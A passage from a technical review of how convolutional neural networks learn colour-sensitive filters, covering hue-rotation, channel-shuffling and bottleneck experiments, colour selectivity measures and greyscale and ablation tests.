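Chowers and Weiss also changed the images while keeping the labels. They multiplied one component of every patch by a constant α, which multiplies its variance by α², and adjusted the stride so that overlapping patches did not interfere. When they changed the variances in the formula in the same way, it still matched the networks' profiles, with both true and random labels. This is stronger evidence for the role of image statistics than a match with unaltered images, because the experiment tests the effect of a deliberate change.

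The formula implies that more colourful photographs could lead to stronger or weaker colour filters, depending on the length of training. Doubling all differences along the orange–blue axis raises its variance from 0.016 to 0.065. The weight on that axis then rises by about 78% if the step size multiplied by the number of steps is 5, but falls by about 13% if the product is 50. It falls in the second case because the weight on a stronger component levels off sooner and at a lower value.

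These experiments don't isolate the effect of colour in ImageNet training. The paper's ImageNet networks are ready-made models trained on true labels, and its experiments with random labels, frozen layers and relabelled images use smaller datasets. None of the experiments changes hue separately from pattern.

### Rotating all the colours

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, changed the colours in the images. Their networks begin with two convolutional layers, the second sometimes very narrow, followed by up to four more. They trained 2,490 such networks in nine settings, mostly on CIFAR-10. To test a unit, they showed the network uniform images of every fully saturated hue and recorded which hues excited and inhibited the unit most.

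In untrained networks, the preferred hues cluster at the six extremes of the RGB range: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. For first-layer filters, the test itself causes this clustering, because a weighted sum always reaches its maximum on the hue circle at one of these six hues. The test reduces a filter's colour direction to a few saturated colours, as clipping does in an optimised image.

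Training made green and magenta more common and the other four less common. Some second-layer units came to prefer orange-red or blue-cyan, which are not corners, so these units must combine the first layer's outputs non-linearly. The increase in green and magenta is consistent with the InceptionV3 palette, which contains both, and with the formula's prediction that the green–magenta axis gains weight late in training. But the increase occurred mainly in the second layer of small networks trained on small images, so it offers only indirect support.

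Harris and colleagues then shifted the hue of every training image by 90 degrees. The orange-red peak moved by the same amount, to green. The other common colours moved to the RGB extremes nearest to their shifted positions. This second result is imprecise because some shifted positions are halfway between two extremes, so a peak at either one would have counted as a match. Green, at 120 degrees, moves to 210 degrees, halfway between cyan and blue, and magenta moves to 30 degrees, halfway between red and yellow.

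The movement of the orange-red peak shows that this preference comes from the images and not from the RGB coordinates. Harris and colleagues found further support for this when they trained networks on images in CIELAB, a colour space with one lightness channel and two opponent channels. The trained networks again had units that preferred orange-red or blue-cyan, but the hues favoured by untrained networks changed to match the extremes of the new coordinates.

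If rotating every image also rotates the colour preference, the preference need not come from the images' statistics, because of a symmetry of gradient descent. The argument below derives this from the update rule and does not come from a publication.

Let Q be a rotation of colour space, applied to the RGB values of every pixel as the network receives them. Suppose that a second network sees the rotated images and starts with correspondingly rotated first-layer filters, Qw instead of w, while its other weights are the same. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so every response is unchanged:

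$$(Qw)\cdot(Qp) = w \cdot p$$

The second network therefore gives the same answers, has the same loss and sends the same error signals δ back to the first layer. Its update is

$$Qw - \eta\sum \delta\, Qp = Q\left(w - \eta\sum \delta\, p\right)$$

The two filters again differ only by the rotation, and this stays true after every later step. If the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred colour direction, rotated starting weights are as likely as the originals. Training on rotated images must then give rotated filters, whatever the labels are.

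Suppose a network learns a red–green filter only because its task is to separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Rotating the hues in every photograph so that red becomes blue makes the same labels depend on the rotated colours, so the filter rotates too. A filter that results purely from colour variance would also rotate, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The ResNet-18 experiment with rotated hues, described earlier, has the same limit. It shows that the images determine the hue sensitivity, but not whether the variances of the colours or their relation to the labels matter more.

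If a preference did not rotate, its cause would have to be tied to particular coordinates, such as the optimiser, unevenly distributed starting weights or the clipping of colour values. The experiment can therefore reveal effects of the coordinates, and the CIELAB result is most useful for this purpose.

The actual experiment departs from the argument in two ways. Harris and colleagues used RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates. Also, a shift of the hue angle is not an exact rotation of RGB space. For example, a shift of 90 degrees turns red (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 1, 0), a vector about 12% longer. A shift of 120 degrees would avoid both problems because it only cycles the three channels, turning red into green, green into blue and blue into red. RMSProp treats all three channels alike, so the filters' channels would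 have to cycle in the same way. This experiment would be a good check of the software but provide no new evidence about the cause of the colours.

### Breaking the link between colour and label

More informative experiments change the relation between colour and label instead of moving all colours together. Harris and colleagues shuffled the red, green and blue channels of each image at random. Most colour-opponent units disappeared, while units that respond to spatial patterns remained. Networks trained on the shuffled images were generally less accurate than those trained on normal colour images, and some were less accurate than those trained on greyscale images.

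Harris and colleagues conclude that colour opponency arises because the network needs to identify colours consistently, probably to help it recognise classes. The update rule supports part of this conclusion. An orange pixel (1, 0.5, 0) has six possible channel orders, whose average is the grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). If the program picks a new random order each time it uses an image, the contributions of hue to a filter largely cancel over many passes, and only those of lightness accumulate.

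Shuffling keeps the total variance of hue the same but divides it equally between the two hue axes. That total is 0.020, using the figures derived earlier from Lucid's colour matrix. So for a network to learn colour filters, hue must vary and also have a stable relation to what the network has to predict.

That relation does not have to be meaningful. When a network memorises random labels, each photograph keeps the same colours and the same arbitrary label, so hue can still help the network identify the photograph. Channel shuffling removes this cue along with any real association, such as the one between bananas and yellow. The result therefore rules out an explanation based on variance alone, but it does not show that object categories have to be linked to colours.

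Stylized ImageNet, a dataset that replaces the texture and colour of each photograph with those of a randomly chosen painting, comes closer to testing that link. The object and its label stay the same, but a banana is no longer reliably yellow. In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) compared ResNet-50 networks trained on the original and the stylized images. They showed the networks 50 objects in 12 colours of equal lightness and saturation. For each object and layer, they worked out which colours produced similar responses, then checked whether this pattern was the same across objects.

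With both training sets, the pattern was nearly the same for all objects in the early layers and depended more and more on the object in the later layers. This change was slightly steeper in the network trained on stylized images when the objects were textured, but the networks did not differ significantly for plain silhouettes. A network therefore learns to process colour and form together even when the colours of its training objects are unreliable.

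This result concerns how colour coding depends on form, not which hues first-layer filters prefer. In another measurement, which included the first layer, Taylor and Xu calculated how far apart a layer's responses to different colours lie. The distances were larger in trained networks than in untrained ones in every layer they sampled, so training on object recognition seems to strengthen the colour signal from the first layer onward. They normalised the distances by the number of units, but this may not correct for trained networks having larger weights overall.

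### Tasks that need colour and tasks that do not

The most controlled evidence for an effect of the task comes from a very small network. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) generated images of coloured polygons on a white background and added each object's surface texture as a fourth input channel. They trained one network to name the objects by shape and another by colour, each with 50 categories and 18 examples per category. They generated the images for both networks in the same way and changed only how the labels were assigned.

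Each network has five filters in its first layer. In the shape-trained network, the filters look identical in the red, green and blue channels. Such filters respond only to lightness, so their optimised images would be grey, black or white. In the colour-trained network, the filters differ between the channels.

Feinman and Lake's shape-trained network did not develop colour filters, even though the images contained plenty of colour. They spread the object colours evenly through RGB space. If the colours fill that space uniformly, the two hue axes account for two thirds of their variance, compared with about 9% of the variance among ImageNet pixels.

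The update rule may explain why the filters are grey. At the edge of an object, the difference between the white background and the object is (1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b). If the error signal depends on shape and not on colour, the differences from all the objects add up to nearly equal amounts of red, green and blue, so the filter becomes grey. Chance correlations could still add some hue, but training also penalized large weights, which shrinks weights that contribute little. Feinman and Lake report that this penalty was critical to performance.

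The comparison shows that changing the labels alone can add or remove colour filters. It does not show how large the effect is in ImageNet, where labels are related to colour but not defined by it. The evidence is also limited to a visual comparison of five filters in one network of each kind.

*Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* provides a natural-image counterpart. Its network, mentioned earlier for its almost purely colour-sensitive filters, detects artificially coloured photographs. The researchers converted a copy of each natural photograph to greyscale and used a colouring program to add plausible colours. The two versions differ only in their colour components, so lightness can't help the network tell them apart.

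Let p be a patch from a natural photograph and p + h the same patch in the recoloured version, where h is the difference in colour. If the two error signals are δ and −δ, their combined contribution to the filter is δp − δ(p + h) = −δh. The lightness pattern, including its edges, cancels, and only the colour difference remains. The filters' lack of orientation probably has a related cause, since a colouring program's errors often extend over broad areas.

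The natural half of the training set comes from ImageNet, and the other half has the same lightness patterns. The lightness statistics are therefore similar to those of an ordinary ImageNet classifier's training images, and the main differences are the task and the recolouring. The task is thus a more likely explanation than differences in the photographs, although the researchers did not train the same network to recognise objects in the same images.

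Colour filters can also dominate when the task has no obvious connection with colour. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, an AlexNet trained on RGB images without human labels learned mostly colour filters. The method, DeepCluster, repeatedly groups the photographs by the network's current outputs and trains the network to predict each photograph's group. When the researchers first applied a Sobel filter to the images, removing colour and emphasising edges, the network developed edge detectors instead.

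Both this network and the usual AlexNet learned from ImageNet photographs, so the dataset alone can't explain why one has mostly colour filters and the other has a mixture. A plausible explanation is that the groups depend on colour. The first grouping uses the outputs of an untrained network, in which an image's overall colour may be one of the strongest signals. If blue photographs fall into the same group, a blue filter helps the network predict the group, and better blue filters then make the next grouping depend more on blue. The paper does not test this explanation.

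The DeepCluster network also used batch normalisation, unlike the original AlexNet, and was trained with a constant step size for 500 passes through the dataset, compared with 90 in the ResNet-18 experiments described earlier. According to the energy-profile formula, longer training moves weight towards the hue axes even if the labels are unrelated to colour. Only a comparison with a network trained on human labels under the same settings would isolate the effect of the objective.

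Harris and colleagues found far fewer colour-opponent units when they trained their networks on Street View House Numbers, a set of small photographs of digits, than when they used CIFAR-10. Units that respond to spatial patterns remained common. The task could explain the difference, because colour matters little for reading a digit, but so could the different colours in the photographs.

These results are compatible with the finding that true and random labels have similar effects. The patch components in CIFAR-10 correlate only weakly with the object categories, so random labels can replace the true ones without much effect. Colour names, recoloured photographs and perhaps DeepCluster's groups correlate strongly with hue, and networks trained with them develop more colour filters. For an ImageNet classifier, it is still unclear how much the categories with typical colours, such as fruits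 or birds, add to what the photographs would produce under any labels.

### Branches and bottlenecks

The architecture can determine where in a network the colour filters appear. Krizhevsky and colleagues divided the original AlexNet between two graphics processors, with 48 first-layer filters on each. The filters on one processor became mostly greyscale and those on the other mostly coloured. This happened in every training run, whatever the starting weights, although which processor had the coloured filters could vary. Voss and colleagues later described similar groupings in InceptionV1 and called the effect branch specialization.

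AlexNet's colour filters gathered in one of its two halves, which ran on separate processors. The photographs and labels cannot explain this, because both halves received the same ones. A likely reason is that the second layer in each half could use only the first-layer filters in that half, so a second-layer filter that needs several colour signals can combine them only if they are in the same half. The division affects which half the filters are in, and an energy profile of all 96 filters would not show this.

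Harris and colleagues studied bottlenecks, layers with very few channels, by varying the width of the second layer from 1 to 32 channels. They counted a unit as colour-opponent if it responded more to some hues than to black and less to others. On CIFAR-10, nearly all units in the narrowest bottlenecks were colour-opponent, and most of these also responded to spatial patterns. In the layer after the bottleneck, most units were not opponent. With wider bottlenecks, up to half of the units in the second layer were not opponent.

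The colours also changed with the architecture. Narrow bottlenecks mostly produced units with simple contrasts between RGB channels, while wide bottlenecks in shallow networks produced more units tuned to intermediate hues such as orange-red. Deeper networks had more units that preferred blue. Harris and colleagues suggest that a narrow layer forces the network to learn an efficient colour code. This is plausible because a single channel can carry information about two opposite colours only if they move its response in different directions.

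Untrained networks had no opponent units, which Harris and colleagues take as evidence that the opponency is learned. The test may exaggerate the difference. If a first-layer unit has a ReLU and its constant starts at zero, its response to black is zero and no colour can lower it, so the unit can't count as opponent whatever its weights are. In a second control, Harris and colleagues gave networks random weights with the same mean and variance as trained ones. These networks did have some opponent units, but not the systematic differences between layers.

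The bottleneck effect is weaker on ImageNet. Harris and colleagues trained three networks of each design on images of 128 by 128 pixels. Opponent units were less common than on CIFAR-10, and their number fell quickly as the bottleneck widened. But these networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy, so the results may be weak evidence about well-trained ImageNet models. Image size probably doesn't explain the weaker effect, because networks trained on a dataset of landscape and city scenes of the same size had many more opponent units. That dataset has only six classes, and the best networks reached about 80% accuracy on it.

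All these bottleneck results describe the second layer or later ones. They show that the capacity of later layers affects how a network represents colour, but they don't show how the first-layer filters change in response.

Large surveys of filters cover many more architectures but mostly leave out colour. For *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected more than 1.4 billion 3 by 3 filters from 647 models trained for 11 kinds of task. Filter patterns were broadly similar across tasks and types of image, with a few exceptions. Among classifiers, however, the filters differed noticeably between models in the first layers as well as the last, which weakens the common view that early layers are nearly interchangeable.

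Their analysis treats the red, green and blue parts of a first-layer filter as three separate filters. A grey edge filter has the same pattern p in all three channels, while an orange–blue edge filter has roughly p, 0 and −p. Separating the parts loses the information about which ones belong together, so the analysis can't distinguish a colour-opponent filter from a set of greyscale ones.

In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) studied newer networks such as ConvNeXt, whose later layers use filters that each process a single channel. They sorted most of these filters into a few simple patterns, such as a bright centre with a dark surround. They left out the first layer, which combines the colour channels, because earlier work had already found Gabor-like filters there.

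The first layer of these newer networks has a property that affects its optimised images. It divides the image into separate patches, as vision transformers do, by moving the filter by its full width at each step. The placements do not overlap, so each pixel falls under exactly one of the filter's weights. The gradient of the channel objective at that pixel is then this one weight instead of the channel sum:

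$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_c(p,q)} = w_c(p \bmod k,\; q \bmod k)$$

where k is the width of the filter and the pixel count starts at zero. With a fixed-length constraint, activation maximization of the filter's weighted sum draws the filter itself, repeated across the image like a tile. A filter that would produce a plain orange image in an older network could therefore produce a repeating pattern in a newer one, although its weights are the same. Strong blurring would bring back the plain colour, because it averages the weights within each tile.

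## Measuring a unit's colour tuning and the network's use of colour

In studies of ImageNet networks, the reported share of first-layer filters that are sensitive to colour is about 7% for VGG-19, 40% for VGG-M and roughly half for AlexNet. Both the networks and the measures differ between these figures, and one widely used measure depends on the colours of the photographs as well as on the filter. A filter's colour tuning also doesn't show whether object recognition depends on the filter's signal. Testing that requires a different kind of experiment.

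These shares come from older networks, AlexNet (2012) and the VGG networks (2014). Newer work largely studies other parts of a network. Bianco (2025), for example, works with the features that a vision transformer computes for each image patch. The formulas and worked numbers for linear filters below follow from the definition of a filter, not from a publication.

### Reading colour from the weights

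The most direct measurement needs no images. It treats a filter's three channel sums as a vector in colour space and describes the vector's direction with two angles. The elevation is 0° for a filter that responds only to hue and 90° for one that responds only to lightness. The azimuth gives the hue. The example filter from the section on visualization has channel sums of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.4, so its light–dark part has a length of 0.12 and its hue part a length of 0.64. Its elevation is about 10°, so it is clearly a colour filter.

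*On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (Flachot, 2022) reports both angles for the 96 first-layer filters in each of 35 AlexNets, one an existing model and 34 newly trained. The axes are the principal components of the training images' pixel colours. The filters fall into two groups of about equal size, divided at an elevation of 45°, with one group responding mostly to colour and the other mostly to lightness.

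The hues of the colour filters cluster along two perpendicular axes, but the distribution is broad, and the axes are visible only when the filters of all 35 networks are pooled. This is expected from the symmetry argument of Maennel and colleagues, which predicts alignment with the image statistics across many filters rather than in each one. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018), an earlier article on AlexNet, describes the two directions as decorrelated and compares them with those of colour-sensitive cells in the primate thalamus.

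In 32 of the same 35 networks, AlexNet's two halves separated colour filters from greyscale ones significantly more than expected by chance. Networks with a clearer separation tended to be more accurate (r = 0.41), although accuracy varied by less than 0.5% across all 35.

Channel sums miss colour filters whose weights cancel. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has the weights (0.2, 0, −0.2) for red, green and blue at each position in its left column, zeros in the middle and (−0.2, 0, 0.2) on the right. It detects edges between orange and blue, yet its channel sums are all zero. Using the weights at every position u avoids the problem:

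$$\text{hue share} = 1 - \frac{\sum_u \left(w(u)\cdot \ell\right)^2}{\sum_u \|w(u)\|^2}, \qquad \ell = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 3}(1,1,1)$$

The share is 1 for the orange–blue edge filter and 0 for Sobel's kernel repeated in all three channels.

### Hue tuning curves

A tuning curve measures the same preference from the outside. The experimenter picks a grey g, shows the network uniform images whose hue runs around a circle centred on that grey, and plots the response against the hue angle θ. To keep lightness fixed, the circle must lie in a plane at right angles to the light–dark axis:

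$$x(\theta) = g + r\,(u_1\cos\theta + u_2\sin\theta)$$

Here u₁ = (1, 0, −1)/√2 runs from blue to orange, u₂ = (−1, 2, −1)/√6 runs from magenta to green, and r sets how colourful the images are. If g is mid-grey, r can be at most 0.61, because a larger circle would need pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. For a linear filter with channel sums W, the response is

$$z(\theta) = b + W\cdot g + r A \cos(\theta - \theta_0)$$

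where A is the length of the hue part of W and θ₀ is its direction. Every linear first-layer filter therefore has a cosine-shaped curve with one peak and, on the opposite side, one trough. The example filter peaks 4° from pure orange, towards green. A following ReLU may flatten the trough, but it cannot add a second peak.

Lightness has to stay fixed because a unit's response to lightness can look like a colour preference. In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk showed VGG-19 a series of 100 uniform images of different hues in the HSV colour system, with saturation and value at their maximum. These images vary in lightness, since red has one channel fully on and yellow has two. A greyscale filter with equal channel sums would respond twice as strongly to yellow, cyan and magenta as to red, green and blue, so its curve would have three peaks. Engilberge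 and colleagues treat the number of peaks as a rough measure of how complex a unit's behaviour is, and most of their units have one or two, so this simple filter would count as complex. They tested only units they had already classified as colour-sensitive, which makes such cases less likely.

The definition of lightness also affects the measured preference. Video standards weight green far more than blue to match human vision, with factors of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 for red, green and blue. By that formula, the blue (0.25, 0.25, 0.69) and the dark yellow (0.33, 0.33, 0.07) have the same luminance, about 0.30. A greyscale filter whose weights sum to 1 in each colour channel responds to them with 1.19 and 0.73, so it would appear to prefer blue. For a network that receives plain RGB values, holding the sum of the channels fixed is safer.

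Testing with uniform images misses the same filters as channel sums do. The orange–blue edge filter above, for example, gives a completely flat curve. Flachot raises this objection to the VGG-19 study by Engilberge and colleagues, who themselves found colour-sensitive units that did not respond to any uniform image.

### Comparing responses to colour and greyscale photographs

To find colour-sensitive units in the first place, Engilberge and colleagues compared each unit's response to a photograph with its response to a greyscale copy. They used 3,000 images from PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 object classes, and 15,000 ImageNet images from matching classes. For unit j, the measure is

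$$S_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(a_j^{(i)} - a_j^{(i')}\right)$$

where a is the unit's activation averaged over all positions, i is a colour image and i′ its greyscale copy. A unit counts as colour-sensitive if S_j is larger in magnitude than twice the standard deviation of S within its layer. By this test, 7.1% of the units in every layer are colour-sensitive, with small variations.

The threshold largely determines that figure. In a normal distribution centred on zero, 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from zero, however wide the distribution is. If every unit in a layer became twice as sensitive to colour, the threshold would double too and the share would stay the same. A relative threshold would therefore produce a low share with any photographs. Flachot suggests that the share is low because the tested object classes, such as planes and sheep, have no typical colour,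 which may also contribute.

Averaging the signed differences also hides some colour responses. In a filter without a ReLU, a stronger response to orange images and a weaker response to blue ones would mostly cancel, leaving the response to the difference between ImageNet's average colour and its greyscale version. For the example filter, this is about 0.03, compared with 0.52 for a strong orange. VGG-19's ReLUs prevent much of the cancellation by removing negative responses.

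### The Neuron Feature and the colour selectivity index

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, let the photographs show what a unit prefers. They ran ImageNet images through VGG-M and cut out the part of each image that a unit responds to. For each unit, they kept up to 100 crops with the highest activations, leaving out any below 70% of the unit's maximum. The Neuron Feature is the weighted average of these crops:

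$$NF = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{a_j}{a_{\max}}\, I_j$$

where I_j is a crop and a_j the activation it produces. A sharp average means that the crops resemble one another, and a blurred one means that they vary.

The colour selectivity index summarises the colours in that average picture. Rafegas and colleagues compute the first principal component v of its pixel colours, giving more weight to pixels that vary little between crops. They then measure the angle between v and the intensity axis b, which runs from black to white:

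$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90^\circ}\arccos\left(\frac{b\cdot v}{\|b\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

An index of 0 means the colours in the Neuron Feature vary only in lightness, and 1 means they vary only in hue. By this measure, 40% of the 96 first-layer filters in VGG-M are colour-selective, compared with 30% in the second layer and around 20% in deeper layers.

A related index from the same research group, which Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, describe and use, compares activations instead of colours:

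$$CSI = 1 - \frac{\sum_j a'_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Here a′_j is the activation for the greyscale version of crop j. The index is 0 if removing the colour makes no difference and 1 if it reduces the unit's activation to zero. The two indices have similar names but measure different things, so their values are not interchangeable.

Both start from the crops that excite a unit most, so they don't measure what inhibits it. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, conclude that early layers represent colour edges in opponent spaces. Harris and colleagues object to calling a unit opponent based only on its preferred crops, because an opponent unit must also respond below its baseline to some colours. For a first-layer filter, the signs of the weights show whether it does.

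### Why averaged photographs are not independent confirmation

If an optimised image and an average of natural crops show the same colour, each seems to confirm the other. For a linear filter, however, both can have the same bias. Suppose the image patches p follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance C, and the filter's response is z = w·p + b. The covariance between the patch and the response is Cw, and the variance of the response is wᵀCw. In a Gaussian distribution, the average of one quantity for a given value of another lies on a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the second. The average patch that produces a response z is therefore

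$$E[p \mid z] = \mu + \frac{z - \bar z}{w^{\mathsf T} C w}\; C w$$

where z̄ is the average response. The departure from the mean patch is proportional to Cw and not to w. Averaging over several high responses, with any weights that depend only on the response, changes the length of this departure but not its direction. Gradient ascent in a decorrelated colour space moves the image in the same direction, because it also multiplies the filter by the covariance.

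For uniform colours, C is the colour covariance Σ, and the example filter can be checked with the figures from Lucid's matrix. Among colours that produce a response two standard deviations above the mean, the average is

$$(0.485,\ 0.456,\ 0.406) + (0.42,\ 0.29,\ 0.12) \approx (0.90,\ 0.74,\ 0.53)$$

This is a pale tan, much like the pale warm tone the decorrelated ascent produced. The filter itself points almost exactly from blue to orange.

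The bias is greater for rare hues. A filter with channel sums of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.4 strongly prefers magenta to green, but the same calculation gives (0.88, 0.77, 0.83), a pinkish light grey. The table compares the measures on the two filters. The middle row assumes that colour and spatial pattern vary independently in the patches, which makes the colours in a Neuron Feature vary along the direction ΣW. The last row uses raw pixels and a constant b of zero.

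| Measure, from 0 (lightness only) to 1 (hue only) | Orange-preferring filter | Magenta-preferring filter |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between channel sums and grey axis, divided by 90° | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Same angle for the Neuron Feature's colours | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Loss of response in greyscale | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Measured by their weights, the two filters are about equally colourful. Measures that depend on natural crops give lower values for both, and much lower for the magenta one, because photographs vary so little along the green–magenta axis. The Neuron Feature and an image optimised in decorrelated colours would both show the magenta filter as pinkish grey, but only because both multiply the filter by the same covariance. Someone who saw the two pictures might wrongly conclude that the filter hardly distinguishes hues.

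The straight-line relation holds for Gaussian data and for other distributions whose contours of equal density are ellipsoids. Real photographs are not Gaussian, and the relation fails for the most extreme crops. The top 100 of 1.2 million images would lie about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, where the formula gives the orange filter's average crop a red value of 1.3, which no pixel can have. The ranking then depends on which saturated objects the photographs contain, which covariance doesn't describe. If there are many traffic cones and few magenta objects, the orange filter's Neuron Feature may come close to its true colour while the magenta filter's stays dull.

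Some published findings may partly reflect this bias. Rafegas and colleagues report that colour-selective units prefer colours that are common in ImageNet. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues compared the distribution of pixel hues in four smaller datasets with the number of filters for each hue in the last convolutional block of networks trained on them. The correlation was above 0.60 for three datasets and between 0.17 and 0.32 for the fourth, a set of flower photographs. But they took each filter's hue from its Neuron Feature, so some correlation would appear even if the filters preferred all hues equally. Flachot gives a similar but more general warning about the Neuron Feature.

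Under the Gaussian assumption, multiplying the average patch's difference from the mean by the inverse covariance would recover the filter. This correction also magnifies errors, by Lucid's figures about 56 times as much along the green–magenta axis as along the light–dark one. It is unnecessary in the first layer, because the weights are available. The Neuron Feature is mainly useful in deeper layers, where nobody can read a colour directly from the weights.

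### Recolouring parts of a patch

A better use of natural patches is to change their colours and measure how a unit's response changes. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, did this with AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. From the 1.2 million ImageNet training images, they selected the patches to which each unit responds most strongly. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each patch into segments of similar colour. They then varied the hue and colourfulness of one segment at a time, left the pattern of light and dark unchanged, and recorded the unit's response.

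For a linear filter, recolouring segment k measures the channel sums within that segment alone. If the patch for the orange–blue edge filter has one segment on the left and another on the right, the sums are (0.6, 0, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0, 0.6). The experiment would find a preference for orange on the left and blue on the right, which could not be found with a uniform image. Recolouring also removes the link between hue and lightness in the photographs, so the colour covariance no longer biases the measured hue. The photographs still determine the segments' shapes, and a poor match between a segment and the filter's pattern would weaken the measured preference.

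In the first layer of all three networks, units again responded either strongly to colour or hardly at all. Filter size affected the kind of colour response. Many of AlexNet's 11-pixel-wide filters are double-opponent, meaning that they prefer different hues in different places. VGG's first-layer filters are only 3 pixels wide, and the colour-sensitive ones mostly prefer a single hue throughout. Double-opponent responses appeared once units covered about 10 pixels.

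This result helps explain the plain colours reported for InceptionV3. Its filters are equally small, and a filter that prefers one hue everywhere has large channel sums. Flachot and Gegenfurtner did not test InceptionV3, so this inference rests on filter size alone.

Preferred hues were widely spread in the early layers but lay mainly along the orange–blue axis in the late layers. This axis, the strongest hue axis in the photographs, is therefore more visible in the tuning of deep units than in the first layer of a single network.

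### Removing colour from the input

None of these measures shows whether the network uses the colour signal. The simplest way to test this is to give a trained network greyscale photographs. When Rafegas and colleagues did this with VGG-M on a subset of ImageNet, its top-1 error (the share of images for which its first guess was wrong) rose from 27.50% to 51.12%, a loss of about a third of its correct first guesses. Its top-5 error (the share for which its first five guesses were all wrong) rose from 10.14% to 26.37%. Rafegas and colleagues describe the test as preliminary, and newer networks may behave differently.

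Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, ran a broader comparison on six datasets, none of which is the full ImageNet. They trained ResNet-18 on images in their original colours, then tested it on images in the original colours, in greyscale, and with the colour channels reordered from red, green, blue to green, blue, red. The table shows accuracy in per cent for networks trained from scratch.

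| Dataset | Classes | Original colours | Greyscale | Swapped channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects) | 10 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 100 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 40.9 | 19.4 | 15.5 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Oxford-Flowers | 102 | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 |

The loss ranges from 6 percentage points on STL-10 to 75 on flowers. Three other architectures showed similar differences between datasets, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the task matters more than the architecture. Networks that started from ImageNet weights depended less on colour, and one still reached 64.8% on flowers in greyscale.

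### The objection that greyscale images are unfamiliar

A network trained on colour photographs may lose accuracy on greyscale images partly because few of its training images were greyscale. A greyscale image puts every colour filter in the first layer near its neutral response at every position at once. Few colour photographs do that, so later layers receive a combination of inputs that they were not trained to handle. The drop in accuracy may therefore reflect both the lost colour information and the network's response to unfamiliar input.

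One of Singh and colleagues' training schemes shows that the second part can be large. They started from ImageNet weights, trained the network on images with randomly swapped channels and other random colour changes, and finished with ordinary colour images. On CUB-200, the resulting network scored 71.5% with the original colours, 69.9% with swapped channels and 45.4% in greyscale. It hardly depended on which colour was where, but removing colour lowered its score by 26 points. Part of this drop is probably due to unfamiliarity, because the training included many swapped images but few, if any, fully grey ones. The network may also have used colour contrast to separate a bird from its background, which works with any set of hues.

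Flachot and Gegenfurtner found that accuracy was lowest when the hue was about 90° from the original, and that it was then lower than for greyscale versions of the same images. This suggests that the networks use hue to recognise objects. The results in the table above also suggest this. But by Singh and colleagues' measure, swapping the channels changes the distribution of pixel values more than converting to greyscale does, so the unfamiliarity of the swapped images could also contribute to the ranking in the table.

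Why 90° is worse than 180°, the opposite hue, is less obvious. Flachot reports that some units respond to two hues in the same segment, and that the second is usually opposite the first. These units would respond least to the hues in between, which may explain the minimum.

Training a second network on greyscale images helps to separate the effects. Let A(c, g) be the accuracy of a network trained in colour and tested in greyscale, with the other combinations written in the same way. The drop then has two parts:

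$$A(c,c) - A(c,g) = \left[A(c,c) - A(g,g)\right] + \left[A(g,g) - A(c,g)\right]$$

The first bracket is the accuracy that colour adds when each network is trained on the kind of input it is tested on. The second is the extra accuracy lost when a network trained with colour is tested without it. If a greyscale-trained VGG-M had reached a hypothetical accuracy of 65%, the first bracket would account for 7.5 of the 23.6 points lost and the second for 16.1. A small first bracket would mean that the task does not require colour, but the colour-trained network could still use it, because a network can come to depend on a signal it could have done without.

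Neither Rafegas and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues trained such a network, so their results don't show how large the first part is for ImageNet.

### Ablating filters and colour directions

Ablation disables chosen parts of the network, whereas greyscale tests affect all of it. To test one first-layer filter, the experimenter replaces its output with something uninformative and measures the accuracy again. Zero is a poor replacement because, after a ReLU, an orange-preferring filter also outputs zero for blue, so setting its output to zero everywhere imitates a blue image. Replacing the output with its average over the dataset avoids this. Another option is to use the filter's output for a different, randomly chosen image, which removes information about the current image but keeps the usual range and pattern of values.

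Removing any active filter may reduce accuracy, so a drop after removing a colour filter does not by itself show that colour matters. As a control, the experimenter can remove other filters that match the colour filter in output variance and in the size of the weights the next layer applies to them. If the experimenter removes ten colour filters, the comparison should use many random sets of ten matched greyscale filters. The loss is evidence of a special role for colour only if it exceeds the losses from nearly all of the random sets. A small loss from removing a single filter proves little, since neighbouring filters may carry the same signal.

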